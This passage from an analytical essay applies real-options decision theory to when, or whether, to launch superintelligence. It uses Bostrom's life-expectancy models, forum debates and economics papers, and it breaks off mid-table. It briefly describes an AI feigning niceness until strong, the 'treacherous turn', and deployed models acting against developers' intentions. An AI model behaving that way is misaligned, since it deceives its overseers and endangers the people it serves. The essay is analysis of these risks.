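Bad news can be about the benefits of superintelligence as well as its dangers. If people discovered that it would do much less for medicine than they had hoped, a launch that had looked worthwhile at a 20 per cent risk might no longer be. That possibility belongs on the right-hand side of the inequality, along with possible warnings about danger.

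It also follows that making the bad outcome less bad does more to hasten a decision than making the good outcome better. *Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) gives an example about subsidies. A firm can pay 6 for a project that earns 1 in each of two periods, and the government will add a subsidy that depends on whether the government's costs turn out low or high, which are equally likely. If the subsidy is 8 when costs are low and nothing when they are high, investing now breaks even on average, and the firm does better to wait until it learns the subsidy. If the subsidy is 5 or 3 instead, the average is still 4, but the firm no longer gains by waiting. Raising the subsidy in the low-cost case would not have removed the gain from waiting, because the firm collects that subsidy whether it invests now or later. For a dangerous technology, the equivalent would be a way to limit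 the damage from a failed launch.

### How waiting ends

In the cases discussed so far, the news comes all at once. Often, though, there is no announcement, and people watch for signs of trouble that may appear. If none do, their absence is evidence that the transition is less dangerous, and this evidence eventually ends the delay.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a system is dangerous, meaning that launching it would certainly cause a catastrophe, and a 70 per cent chance that it is safe. If it is dangerous, there is a 50 per cent chance in each period before launch that a warning sign will appear. A safe system never gives a false alarm. The chance of seeing no warning in the first period is then 0.7 (the system is safe) plus 0.15 (it is dangerous but nothing shows), or 0.85. After such a period, the probability that the system is dangerous should fall to 0.15/0.85, or about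 18 per cent. After a second period without a warning, it should fall to about 10 per cent.

Once the danger has become apparent, W is −1, so the gain from waiting one more period equals the chance that the danger will become apparent in that period.

| Quiet periods so far | Suspicion that the system is dangerous | Gain from waiting one more period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.150 |
| 1 | 18% | 0.088 |
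| 2 | 10% | 0.048 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.025 |

If each period of delay lowers the payoff by 0.05, the decision-maker should wait two periods and then launch if no warning has appeared. The chance of catastrophe would then still be 10 per cent. Waiting ends when another period is too unlikely to reveal anything to justify the delay, which may be well before the danger has been ruled out. Assessed at the start, this policy reduces the chance of launching a dangerous system from 30 per cent to 7.5 per cent, because waiting two periods would expose three-quarters of dangerous systems.

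Each quiet period halves the odds that the system is dangerous, from 3:7 to 3:14 to 3:28. Acemoglu and Lensman use a continuous version of this process, which they summarise as "no news is good news". If μ is the belief that a disaster will come and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) while nothing happens. In their model, the best policy is therefore to adopt the technology in a few sectors at first and speed up only once society is fairly sure that there will be no disaster.

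A quiet period is informative only if a dangerous system would probably have revealed itself in that time. If the chance of the danger showing were 10 per cent per period instead of 50, a quiet period would lower the suspicion only from 30 to 28 per cent. The gain from waiting would be 0.03, less than the 0.05 lost by waiting, so the decision-maker should launch immediately. The uncomfortable result is that the case for delay gets weaker as people get worse at detecting danger. The launch is no safer than before, but there is less to gain from putting it off. A better response, if it is available, is to improve the tests first. Raising the chance of detection back to 50 per cent would make waiting worthwhile again.

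### Would this have delayed the industrial revolution?

People who argue for caution about AI often use a much simpler argument. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* describes it as the claim that we should hold off on an irreversible action we could still take later, because waiting preserves option value, even if acting would be right if this were our only chance.

In February 2024, Matthew Barnett objected to this argument in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020), a running thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought the same heuristic would have favoured delaying the industrial revolution and many kinds of moral and social change. A commenter, Emre Kaplan, replied that the changes AI brings will very likely be irreversible, and that people can still learn about AI by studying it. He thought a 2 per cent better chance of reaching "utopia" instead of "mediocrity"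 was worth far more than reaching utopia ten years sooner. Barnett answered that every action is irreversible in a sense, and large changes more so than small ones, so Kaplan's argument seemed to be just an argument for delaying large changes in general.

Another commenter, Michael_PJ, doubted that anyone could have used the information gained by delaying the industrial revolution, but said that delay might have been right if they could have. We can see in hindsight that the revolution went well overall, but that doesn't show that caution would have been wrong beforehand.

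Barnett is right about the simple argument, but the bad news principle involves more than that. Making a change ten times larger makes both the loss from delay and the possible mistake ten times larger, so size alone is no reason to wait. Irreversibility is a reason to wait only if something might be learned in time. Someone who wanted to delay the steam engine by ten years would have needed to name a discovery that might come in those years and make people glad they hadn't built it. They would also have needed a way to act on that discovery. If Michael_PJ is right that nobody could have used the information, waiting would have gained nothing, and under the principle people should have gone ahead.

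Kaplan's comparison has the right form, since it weighs a gain from delay against a loss. If every year of utopia counts equally and mediocrity is no better than the present, an extra 2 per cent chance of utopia outweighs the loss of ten years of it only if utopia would last more than 500 years. But he doesn't say what people might learn in those ten years that would improve the odds that much.

Michael_PJ's point about hindsight applies more widely. In the 20 per cent example, a decision-maker who waits will receive good news three times out of four and will then have lost f for nothing, but the decision to wait may still have been correct. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 open letter in which prominent figures called for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had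 taught people a great deal. The absence of harm is weak evidence that the signatories were wrong in 2023, since a justified pause would often turn out to have been unnecessary. The lessons from scaling are a better objection. If they came from building larger systems, a pause would have produced fewer of them, and the assumption that news arrives even while we wait would have been false.

Barnett's other writing suggests that his real disagreement is about the quantities in the inequality. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett 2026) bases its case for speed on what AI could do for billions of people alive today, including faster medical progress and greater prosperity, which amounts to arguing that f is large. In April 2024, Barnett wrote that aligning AI with human values will probably be fairly easy. He was sceptical of the "treacherous turn", in which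 an AI pretends to be nice while it is weak and turns on humanity once it is strong. Decisive bad news is unlikely if he is right. But if he is wrong about the treacherous turn, merely watching for trouble would not help, because a dangerous system would behave like a safe one until after the launch. Only a test that could expose the pretence would then be worth waiting for.

In the same post, Barnett said he probably wouldn't cure ageing if doing so raised the probability of human extinction by something like 40 percentage points. Evidence of a risk that large would therefore count as bad news even for someone who wants AI to go faster.

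## How bad would the evidence have to be?

Barnett's 40 percentage points is a rough personal answer to a question one can put exactly: how likely must catastrophe be before never launching becomes the better choice? Let G be what success would gain and L what catastrophe would lose, both compared with never launching. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the net value of launching is

W = (1 − p)G − pL.

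This is zero when p equals the break-even risk,

p* = G/(G + L).

In the 20 per cent example, G and L were equal, so the break-even risk was 50 per cent. If a catastrophe were three times as bad as success is good, the break-even risk would be 25 per cent.

If bad news leaves the estimated risk below p*, launching is still better than never launching. Above p*, launching is worse by (G + L)(p − p*), so the loss grows in proportion to how far the estimate exceeds p*. An estimate of 65 per cent exceeds a p* of 50 per cent by 15 points, which gives the loss of 0.30 found earlier.

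A high break-even risk also limits how probable decisive bad news can be, because the possible future estimates must average to the present one. Someone who now puts the risk at 20 per cent can give at most a 40 per cent chance to news that would raise that estimate to 50 per cent, and at most a 21 per cent chance to news that would raise it to 97 per cent.

### Forty years against 1,400

The figure of 97 per cent comes from Bostrom's simplest model, in which the only choice is to launch superintelligence immediately or never. People can expect to live another 40 years without it and another 1,400 if the launch succeeds. He gets the 40 by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of roughly 73. He gets the 1,400 by assuming that medicine would hold everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the rate for a healthy person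 in their early twenties in a rich country. Success then gains 1,360 years and catastrophe loses 40, so the break-even probability of catastrophe, p*, is 1,360/1,400, or 97 per cent.

His general formula uses mortality rates and allows for a change in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

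p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

This is the same break-even risk in other terms. At a constant death rate m, people live 1/m years on average, so never launching is worth q₀/m₀ and success is worth q₁/m₁. Bostrom gives these values:

| Life expectancy after success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

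In the second row, superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because it fails to stop ageing. News about medicine could therefore change the decision as much as news about danger. At a 40 per cent risk, launching is far better than never launching if success brings 1,400 years of life, but worse if it brings 60 years of the same quality.

In the 1,400-year case, hardly any evidence about danger is worth waiting for. Suppose the estimated risk is 20 per cent, so that launching is worth 1,120 expected years, and a perfect test could settle whether the launch would be catastrophic. There is a 20 per cent chance that the test would prevent a catastrophe and save people their remaining 40 years, so it is worth 8 expected years. But people go on dying at a rate of one in 40 a year while they wait, which cancels that gain in less than four months.

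Bostrom also posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, where a reader complained that he could just as well have chosen a lifespan of a million years, or a billion. Bostrom replied that he had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy rises even at high levels of risk. A longer lifespan would only move p* from 97 per cent towards 100. p* depends more on who gets the extra years. Another reader asked what would happen if only 3,000 billionaires lived to 1,400. Average life expectancy across eight billion people would then rise by about 0.0005 years, and the break-even risk would be about one in 80,000.

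The result also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Bostrom notes that some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human interests), so the tolerable probability of misalignment could exceed 97 per cent. One LessWrong reader worried instead that large numbers of people could end up in inescapable servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of a life as bad as present life is good, L would be 1,440 years and p* would fall to 49 per cent.

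### Do people want the extra years that much?

In the simple model, the 1,400th year of life counts as much as the next one. Bostrom doubts that most people value them equally. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. In a later model he therefore values a life of x years at x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a higher γ means that extra years add less. He tries γ values of 0.15, 0.26 and 0.35, based on studies of health choices. At 0.26, doubling a life makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, which explains why people would refuse the coin toss. But 1,400 years is still worth about 14 times as much as 40, and p* is still 93 per cent, falling to 90 per cent when γ is 0.35.

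Discounting later years simply because they are later makes a much bigger difference. At Bostrom's middle discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 40 years have a present value of 18 years and 1,400 years have a present value of 33, which lowers p* to 44 per cent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, p* is 72 per cent, and it falls to 61 per cent if extra years also have diminishing value. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends mainly on valuing a year in the distant future as highly as next year.

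Some people hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that a life is complete at about seventy and further years add little. A typical person aged 30 with 40 years left would reach that point anyway, so on this view a longer life adds nothing, and p* is only 50 per cent even if superintelligence makes life twice as good. Bostrom suspects that the view confuses old age with the illness, loneliness and decline that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives even in poor health, but weaker evidence about how much anyone would value a tenth century of life.

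The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that people's preferences resemble those in these models. He writes that the average person, if asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would most likely react with disbelief rather than answer 95 per cent, 20 or even 1. He cites no survey, but his guess is believable. A break-even risk of 1 per cent would mean that people think the loss 99 times as bad as the gain is good. Diminishing value alone would produce that result only if γ were above 0.99, far outside the range from the health studies. People who refuse at 1 per cent are therefore probably protecting something besides their own remaining years, such as their children or the survival of humanity. Or they may not believe that anyone can offer them a thousand years.

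Bostrom thinks people's concern for each other may roughly cancel out, since old people may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while young people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents. Häggström objects that this covers only people alive today, and that he also cares about future generations. He adds that nobody should take such a step without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

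Consent matters partly because the break-even risk differs from person to person. If success adds 20 years to everyone's life, someone with five years left breaks even at a risk of 80 per cent and a child with 70 years left at 22 per cent. An average over the population hides that conflict. It might be wrong to impose a launch on people who had refused it, even if it raised everyone's life expectancy.

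Bostrom has answered similar objections from readers on LessWrong. He wrote that it would be misleading to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable, since the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level, although his own tables of these figures have "Acceptable AI-risk" in their titles. He doesn't endorse the view that only existing people count, but thinks it may be one component of a more plausible ethics. When discussing who decides, he returned to the surgery comparison and said that one can analyse the trade-offs for a patient who will make the final decision.

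One reader challenged a footnote in which Bostrom lets p stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The model then treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people. The reader thought that almost everyone would be horrified by a plan to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet the gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because it will probably leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom replied that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the consequences are the same. He also pointed out that the certain deaths would leave people with very unequal outcomes. Neither reply addresses the chance that nobody survives, which matters in its own right only if future generations count.

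### When future generations count

Bostrom took that wider view in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Very advanced technology could sustain a vast number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so each year of delay loses an enormous amount of value. He still concludes that standard utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The scale of this estimate follows from the lifespan of galaxies, since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years.

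It would be natural to infer that anyone who cares about future generations should refuse to launch at a much lower risk. This doesn't follow, because *Astronomical Waste* compares reaching the technology sooner with reaching it later, while the break-even risk compares launching with never launching. Let V be the value of the whole future after a successful transition and N its value if the transition never happens, and count extinction as zero. Then G is V − N and L is N, so

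p* = 1 − N/V.

If never making the transition would lose 99 per cent of the future's value, p* is 99 per cent, which is even higher than the figure for people now alive in Bostrom's simple model. If a world without the transition would be 90 per cent as good as one with it, p* is only 10 per cent.

People therefore need a view of the world without superintelligence as well as of the danger of launching it. Bostrom's 2026 paper describes that world as facing a background existential risk that will probably grow as other powerful technologies appear, which would make N small. Several of his LessWrong readers were more hopeful and thought that enhanced human intelligence, better biotechnology and less autonomous AI could deliver many of the benefits of superintelligence. If that raised N to 80 per cent of V, evidence of a 30 per cent risk would be enough to rule out launching.

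An advance made without superintelligence can also count as bad news, in the sense that it would make people regret having launched. Suppose ordinary medicine extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 700. In Bostrom's simple model, the break-even risk would fall from 97 to 50 per cent, even though the launch would be no more dangerous.

### News that justifies waiting longer

Bad news can justify a delay without pushing the risk above p*, as long as people can still gain something by waiting longer. As with Bernanke's unused option, launching can be better than never launching but worse than waiting another year.

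In the earlier case, success is worth +1 and catastrophe −1, and next period's news will put the risk at either zero or 40 per cent, with equal odds. That news alone was not worth waiting for. But if a perfect test will also be available one period later, and the news puts the risk at 40 per cent, launching at that point is worth 0.2, while waiting for the test is worth 0.6 before subtracting the loss from delay. Someone who had already launched would regret it, even though the risk is below the break-even level of 50 per cent.

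At the start, launching immediately is worth 0.6 and waiting is worth 0.8. Waiting always takes one period and half the time takes a second, so it is the better plan if each period of delay loses less than about 0.13. A decision-maker who kept waiting at 40 per cent, with nothing more to learn and no way to make the system safer, would give up the benefits and gain nothing in return.

The risk that justifies waiting for a safety test can be much lower than the risk that justifies never launching. In Bostrom's model of life expectancy, launching is better than never launching at any risk below 97 per cent. But if a perfect test is one year away, it is worth waiting for at any risk above about 46 per cent. If the test is ten years away, that threshold rises to 88 per cent, because so many people would die before the result came.

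For someone who counts future generations, the risk that would justify giving up superintelligence forever is far higher than the risk that would justify a delay. Suppose a successful transition would lead to a billion good years, and a world without it would have 1 per cent of that value. Giving it up would then be worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe exceeded 99 per cent. But a year's delay loses only a billionth of the future, so waiting a year for a perfect test is worthwhile at any risk above about one in ten million, provided nothing else destroys the world in the meantime. The same person can therefore support a pause to investigate a very small risk and still oppose giving up superintelligence forever unless catastrophe is almost certain.

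### When nobody can trust the probabilities

These calculations depend on how likely the worst findings are, and estimates of this are the least reliable. Nobody has launched a superintelligence, so there is no record of how often launches go wrong. If p* is 97 per cent and there is only one later date, the case for delay may depend on whether some finding would justify a risk estimate of 99 per cent or only 95, and nobody can estimate such a risk that precisely.

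Lower thresholds have the same problem. In the 20 per cent example, two experts might agree on the current estimate, but the first might put the chance of news that raises it to 65 per cent at one in four and the second at one in twenty. The gain from waiting is then 0.075 by the first expert's estimate and 0.015 by the second's. If the loss from delay is 0.02, the first should wait and the second should launch.

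Economists call it ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, when a decision-maker can't settle on a single set of odds and has to consider a range. Ferrari, Li and Riedel (2020), in *A Knightian Irreversible Investment Problem*, study a firm that can add production capacity over time but can never sell it. The firm dislikes ambiguity, so it judges each plan by the least favourable odds it considers possible. In the case they solve explicitly, the firm should invest as if it were certain of the worst case, in which business conditions have the weakest trend. It builds less capacity when it faces more ambiguity.

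Ferrari and colleagues ask how much a firm should invest, whereas a launch is all or nothing and the question is when to do it. The effect of the same worst-case rule on the timing of a launch depends on what is ambiguous. Suppose that success is worth +1 and catastrophe −1, that a perfect test is due next period, and that experts can say only that the risk of catastrophe is between 10 and 40 per cent. Both plans do worst at a risk of 40 per cent, where launching now is worth 0.2 and waiting is worth 0.6. The gain from waiting is therefore 0.4, twice what it would be if the experts agreed on a risk of 20 per cent.

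Suppose everyone agrees on the 20 per cent, but nobody knows whether the test will work. If it had an even chance of working, waiting would gain 0.1, before subtracting what is lost by delaying. A decision-maker who assumes the worst expects the test to fail, so they see nothing to gain by waiting and launch at once.

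## What if the chance to launch can be lost while waiting?

Bernanke's investor can always build next year if he doesn't build this year. People deciding when to launch superintelligence have no such guarantee. Some of them will die during the wait, and a war or a pandemic might end civilisation altogether. To allow for this, let h be the background hazard over one period, and suppose for now that a successful launch would remove it. A decision-maker who waits then reaches the later date with probability 1 − h, so the two plans are worth:

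Launch now: f + E[W]

Wait: (1 − h) × E[max(W, 0)]

Launching now is at least as good as waiting if and only if

f + h × E[max(W, 0)] ≥ E[max(−W, 0)].

The right-hand side is unchanged and depends only on bad news. The left-hand side has a new term, the hazard multiplied by the value of launching in the cases where the news is good. Good news therefore affects the timing again, and it favours launching now.

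The high price cancelled out of the decision about the machine because the firm would sell at that price in every later year even if it waited. But someone who dies during the wait never reaches the good years, and loses more the better those years would have been.

In the 20 per cent example, waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.075, and launching after good news is worth 0.675 on average. If f is zero, waiting is better only if h is below 0.075/0.675, or about 11 per cent. In the example with worse news, where there is a one-in-five chance of learning that the risk is 80 per cent, the two figures are 0.12 and 0.72, and the limit rises to about 17 per cent. A positive f lowers these limits. If f is 0.02, the first limit falls from about 11 per cent to about 8 per cent.

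Suppose the good news in the first case also revealed that success would be worth 2 instead of 1. This would not change the timing if there were no hazard, but with a hazard it roughly doubles what people lose by not surviving to the launch, so the limit falls from 11 per cent to about 5.

### Individual deaths and human extinction

The limit on h is much lower in Bostrom's simplest model, where success gains 1,360 years of life and catastrophe loses 40. Suppose the estimated risk is 20 per cent, and there is a 10 per cent chance of learning next period that it is really 99 per cent. Otherwise the estimate falls to about 11 per cent. At a risk of 99 per cent, launching loses 26 expected years compared with never launching, so a 10 per cent chance of avoiding that mistake is worth 2.6 years. If the estimate falls instead, launching gains about 1,203 expected years, or 1,083 after multiplying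 by the 90 per cent probability of that outcome. Even if f is zero, waiting one period is better than launching now only if h is below 2.6/1,083, or about 0.24 per cent.

In Bostrom's model, the death rate before the launch is 2.5 per cent a year, more than ten times that limit. The news would be worth waiting for if it were due within five weeks, but not if it took a year.

The chance that humanity dies out in a given year is far smaller. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, estimated various risks to humanity. The median specialist put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. Spread evenly over the 78 years, these come to about 0.08 and 0.013 per cent a year. Both figures include extinction caused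 by AI, so the risk from everything else should be lower. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) cites Toby Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 per century for natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which is 0.0001 per cent a year.

To see what difference this makes, keep the ratio of gain to loss the same but apply it to humanity as a whole. This amounts to assuming that a future without superintelligence would be worth one thirty-fifth of a future with it. The limit is still 0.24 per cent, but the longest wait that the news could justify changes enormously:

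| Loss that counts as the background hazard | Chance per year | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people now alive | 2.5% | 5 weeks |
| Extinction, median specialist | 0.08% | 3 years |
| Extinction, median superforecaster | 0.013% | 19 years |
| Extinction from natural causes only | 0.0001% | 2,400 years |

If the news will take a year to arrive, someone concerned only with people now alive should launch at once, and someone concerned with humanity's whole future should wait. They can disagree even if they accept all the same probabilities, because they count different things as lost. An old person who dies during the delay never gets the 1,400 years, but humanity can still reach the launch because others will have been born in the meantime.

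The last row of the table shows that natural disasters alone give almost no reason to hurry. Dangers that people create give a stronger reason. McAleese warns that a delay could expose humanity to other new technologies, such as synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, without an aligned superintelligence to help control them. An average yearly risk would then be a poor guide, because one dangerous invention during the wait could add more risk than all the years before it.

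People who take the long view also have to consider that the chance to launch could be lost without anyone dying. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong includes a brief moratorium becoming a permanent ban. When the launch date arrived, the people in charge might put it off again and again, or new decision-makers might have taken over with their own reasons for delay. He thinks competition would probably prevent this if there were several developers, but he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

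The formula also covers this case, because a permanent ban has the same outcome as never launching. With the numbers above, a one-in-400 chance that the pause would never end is enough to cancel the value of the news, even if there is no danger of extinction. Someone who cares mainly about future generations can oppose a pause for this reason, but only if they think a future without superintelligence would be much worse. With the payoffs in the 20 per cent example, the chance of a permanent ban would have to exceed 11 per cent to outweigh the value of the news.

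### When five weeks becomes years

The five-week limit also depends on how people value the distant future. If they discount later years at Bostrom's middle rate of 3 per cent, success adds only about 14 discounted years and catastrophe takes away about 18. It is then worth waiting nearly four years for the same news, even though people still die at a rate of 2.5 per cent a year. Discounting makes the delay itself worse, but it reduces the value of the extra centuries far more.

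The death rate may not stay at 2.5 per cent either. Bostrom suggests that AI systems nearly capable enough to launch could make the world more dangerous, for instance by spreading the ability to make bioweapons or by provoking a major war. They could also speed up medicine, but new treatments need long trials and take time to reach most people. He therefore thinks any sudden change in mortality around that time is more likely to be a rise, which would favour shorter delays.

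A successful treatment for ageing would have the opposite effect. Suppose that, without superintelligence, medicine cut the death rate by 90 per cent, to 0.25 per cent a year. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 400, so a successful launch would gain 1,000 years and a catastrophe would lose 400. It would then be worth waiting about 21 years for the same news. Much of that increase comes from the lower death rate during the wait, but people would also have ten times as much life to lose in a failed launch.

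### Events that might come at any time

The hazards so far have had known rates, but people often know roughly what might spoil an opportunity without knowing when. Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda (2003), in *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events*, study a firm deciding when to launch a finished product. The profit it could earn grows at a steady rate until some unknown date, such as when a rival product appears, and then shrinks towards zero. The firm knows how likely each date is. It must pay an entry cost it can't recover, and it cares only about average profit.

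If the firm doesn't enter immediately, its best plan is to choose a date, enter then if profits are still growing, and never enter if the decline has already begun. Waiting a moment longer gives up the current profit, but it saves the interest on the entry cost and avoids the loss the firm would suffer if it entered just before the decline began. The firm should choose the date when the profit it would give up equals the sum of these two savings.

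In their numerical example, entry costs 7,000, profit starts at 625 a year, and growth and interest are both 5 per cent. The decline begins after two years on average. When the variance of its date is 5, the firm should wait about seven months, until profit reaches 643 a year. At that point, the profit the firm gives up by waiting equals the 350 a year it saves in interest plus the expected loss of 293 a year it avoids. That expected loss is the chance of the decline beginning, about 0.52 per year, times the 566 the firm would lose if it had just entered.

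The bad news principle still holds here, since the firm considers only the bad event that might happen next. But greater uncertainty about the date can make that event less likely to happen next. Suppose a decline will begin in either year 3 or year 5, with even odds. A firm still waiting at the start of year 3 has an even chance of seeing it begin that year. If the possible years were 1 and 7 instead, the average would be the same and the uncertainty greater, but a firm that saw no decline in year 1 could enter in year 3 knowing that none would begin until year 7.

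Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda prove that spreading out the event's possible dates, while keeping their average the same, brings entry forward if and only if it lowers the chance of the event at the moment the firm would have entered. In their example, they report that raising the variance from 5 to 40 brings entry forward from 0.58 years to 0.2. The 0.2 seems too low, since solving their entry condition with the same inputs gives about 0.53. For a variance of 8, it gives 0.62, where they report 0.56. In this example, more uncertainty therefore delays entry slightly at first and then brings it forward. The effect is small, but it shows that more uncertainty need not mean more delay.

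In their model, the decline never reverses. In *Irreversible Investment in Stochastically Cyclical Markets*, Ruiz-Aliseda and Wu (2007) let the market recover, perhaps several times, but the firm doesn't know whether the present decline is the last. Their example is floppy disk drives, which survived zip drives but not USB and CD drives. The longer a decline lasts, the less likely it is to be temporary. Something similar may apply to a moratorium on superintelligence. A ban that has lasted a year longer than planned might still end, but its supporters should treat the overrun as evidence that it could become permanent.

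Launching a product doesn't protect the firm from the decline, so a high chance of an imminent decline is a reason to wait. But if a successful superintelligence would prevent a nuclear war, a high chance of imminent war is a reason to launch it sooner. For someone who can't tell whether the war would come soon or in a hundred years, the strength of that reason depends on how likely war is during the proposed delay and whether launching would prevent it.

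### When the launch doesn't remove the danger

McAleese assumes that an aligned superintelligence would remove all further existential risk, because it would pose no danger itself and would be powerful enough to deal with every other danger. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets out conditions under which it would be a mistake to prepare only for alignment now and rely on an aligned superintelligence to solve the problems that arise afterwards.

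If the launch leaves the background hazard exactly as it was, the people who would have died while waiting die under either plan. The good news cancels again, and the decision-maker should launch now if and only if

f ≥ (1 − h) × E[max(−W, 0)].

The hazard now makes only a small difference, because a mistaken launch does no further harm to people who would have died anyway. In the 20 per cent example, the gain from waiting falls from 0.075 to 0.0675 if the hazard is 10 per cent. In the earlier case, where a successful launch would have removed the hazard, the same 10 per cent would have reduced the gain almost to zero.

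A launch could also succeed at first but create a danger that lasts as long as the system is in use. Suppose that after a successful launch there is still a 1 per cent chance each year that AI kills everyone. With Bostrom's figures, average remaining life would then be about 93 years instead of 1,400. The break-even risk for the launch itself would fall from 97 per cent to 57 per cent, and the news that had been worth a five-week wait would be worth a wait of more than four years. If the continuing danger were 2.5 per cent a year, the launch would not lengthen life at all, and only a better quality of life could justify it.

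*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines a case in which this danger grows with the economy, so the yearly risk of extinction rises faster when AI raises consumption faster. Whether the AI future is still worth choosing depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If it loses value quickly, a planner should accept very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. The planner can accept much more risk if it loses value slowly, and more still if growth is faster.

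Part of the danger may begin well before any final launch. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of moving to a more capable AI model from the danger of keeping the current one in use. A pause in development stops only the first while it lasts, because a model already in use may still act against its developers' intentions. A pause that begins after powerful models have spread therefore has a higher background hazard than an earlier one. If people could take those models out of use during the pause, they would remove that part of the hazard, and that reason to hurry, without launching anything.

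## What if waiting makes the launch safer?

Bernanke's factory is the same whether the investor builds it this year or next, but engineers might be able to use a delay to make a superintelligence less dangerous. Delay can then be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything, and after good news as well as bad.

In the example with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, success is worth +1 and catastrophe −1. Suppose no news is coming, but safety work will halve the risk by next period. The value of launching will then rise from 0.6 to 0.8. Ignoring f, the loss from delay, waiting gains 0.2, well over twice the 0.075 gained from news alone.

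To combine news and progress, let s be the amount by which a period of safety work raises the value of launching, given the news, and let W be the value of launching without that work. Ignoring the background hazard for the moment, the two plans are worth:

Launch now: f + E[W]

Wait: E[max(W + s, 0)]

Subtract E[W] from both lines, and the decision-maker should launch now if and only if

f ≥ E[max(s, −W)].

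If s is always zero, this reduces to the earlier rule, in which good news contributes nothing. With safety progress, good news contributes s because a decision-maker who waited will launch a safer system, so the bad news principle no longer holds.

The size of s is the fall in risk multiplied by G + L, the difference in value between success and catastrophe. If good news puts the risk at 5 per cent and safety work then halves it, s is 0.05. If the risk is already zero, s is zero. A larger prize raises s, so it can now favour waiting, though it may also raise f.

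The combined gain from news and progress is not the sum of their separate gains. The table uses the earlier example, in which the news has a 0.75 probability of putting the risk at 5 per cent and a 0.25 probability of putting it at 65 per cent. The gains are shown before subtracting f.

| Fall in risk during the wait | Gain from progress alone | Gain from news alone | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|
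| None | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A tenth | 0.04 | 0.075 | 0.0825 |
| A half | 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.2 |

In the last row, safety work reduces even the 65 per cent risk to 32.5 per cent, which is low enough to make launching worthwhile. The decision-maker would launch next period whatever the news, so the news adds nothing to the value of waiting.

### When to stop waiting

Bostrom credits the simplest timing rule to Binder (2021). In Binder's model, the only aim is to reach a successful transition at some point, and two dangers stand in the way. Something else may destroy humanity before the launch, or the launch itself may do so. If the background hazard is h a year, humanity survives to date t with probability e^(−ht). If the risk of launching on that date is p(t), the overall chance of success is

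e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t)).

Waiting a little longer shrinks the first factor at the rate h. It enlarges the second at the rate at which the chance of a safe launch is growing, in proportion to its present size. The decision-maker should wait as long as the second rate is higher, and launch when the two are equal. If the risk falls at a constant rate k, the chance of a safe launch grows at the rate kp/(1 − p). Setting this equal to h gives the risk at which to launch:

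p = h/(h + k).

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth every year, which makes k about 0.105, and suppose h is the 0.08 per cent a year implied by the median specialist's estimate of extinction risk. In the first year, the chance of a safe launch rises from 80 to 82 per cent, a proportional gain of 2.5 per cent. This is about thirty times the hazard, so waiting is clearly right. Each later year adds less, because there is less risk left to reduce. The yearly gain falls to the level of the hazard after 31 years, when the risk is about 0.75 per cent. Waiting that long exposes humanity to a 2.5 per cent chance of dying out before the launch, but it raises the overall chance of success from 80 to about 97 per cent.

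If h is instead 2.5 per cent, the death rate for people now alive in Bostrom's model, the rule is to launch once the risk has fallen to 19 per cent, which takes only five months. The value of a successful launch doesn't affect the answer in either case, because Binder's model assigns zero value to any outcome without one.

### Bostrom's delays

Bostrom's first timing model also counts the years people live before the launch, and allows for some deaths after it. With a yearly death rate of m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, life expectancy is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

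(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

If the risk is already below that level, they should launch at once. With his usual figures of 40 and 1,400 years, and a risk that falls by a tenth a year, the level is 18.6 per cent. A starting risk of 20 per cent takes eight months to fall that far, and one of 50 per cent takes more than nine years. His results for other cases include these:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
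|---|---|---|---|---|---|
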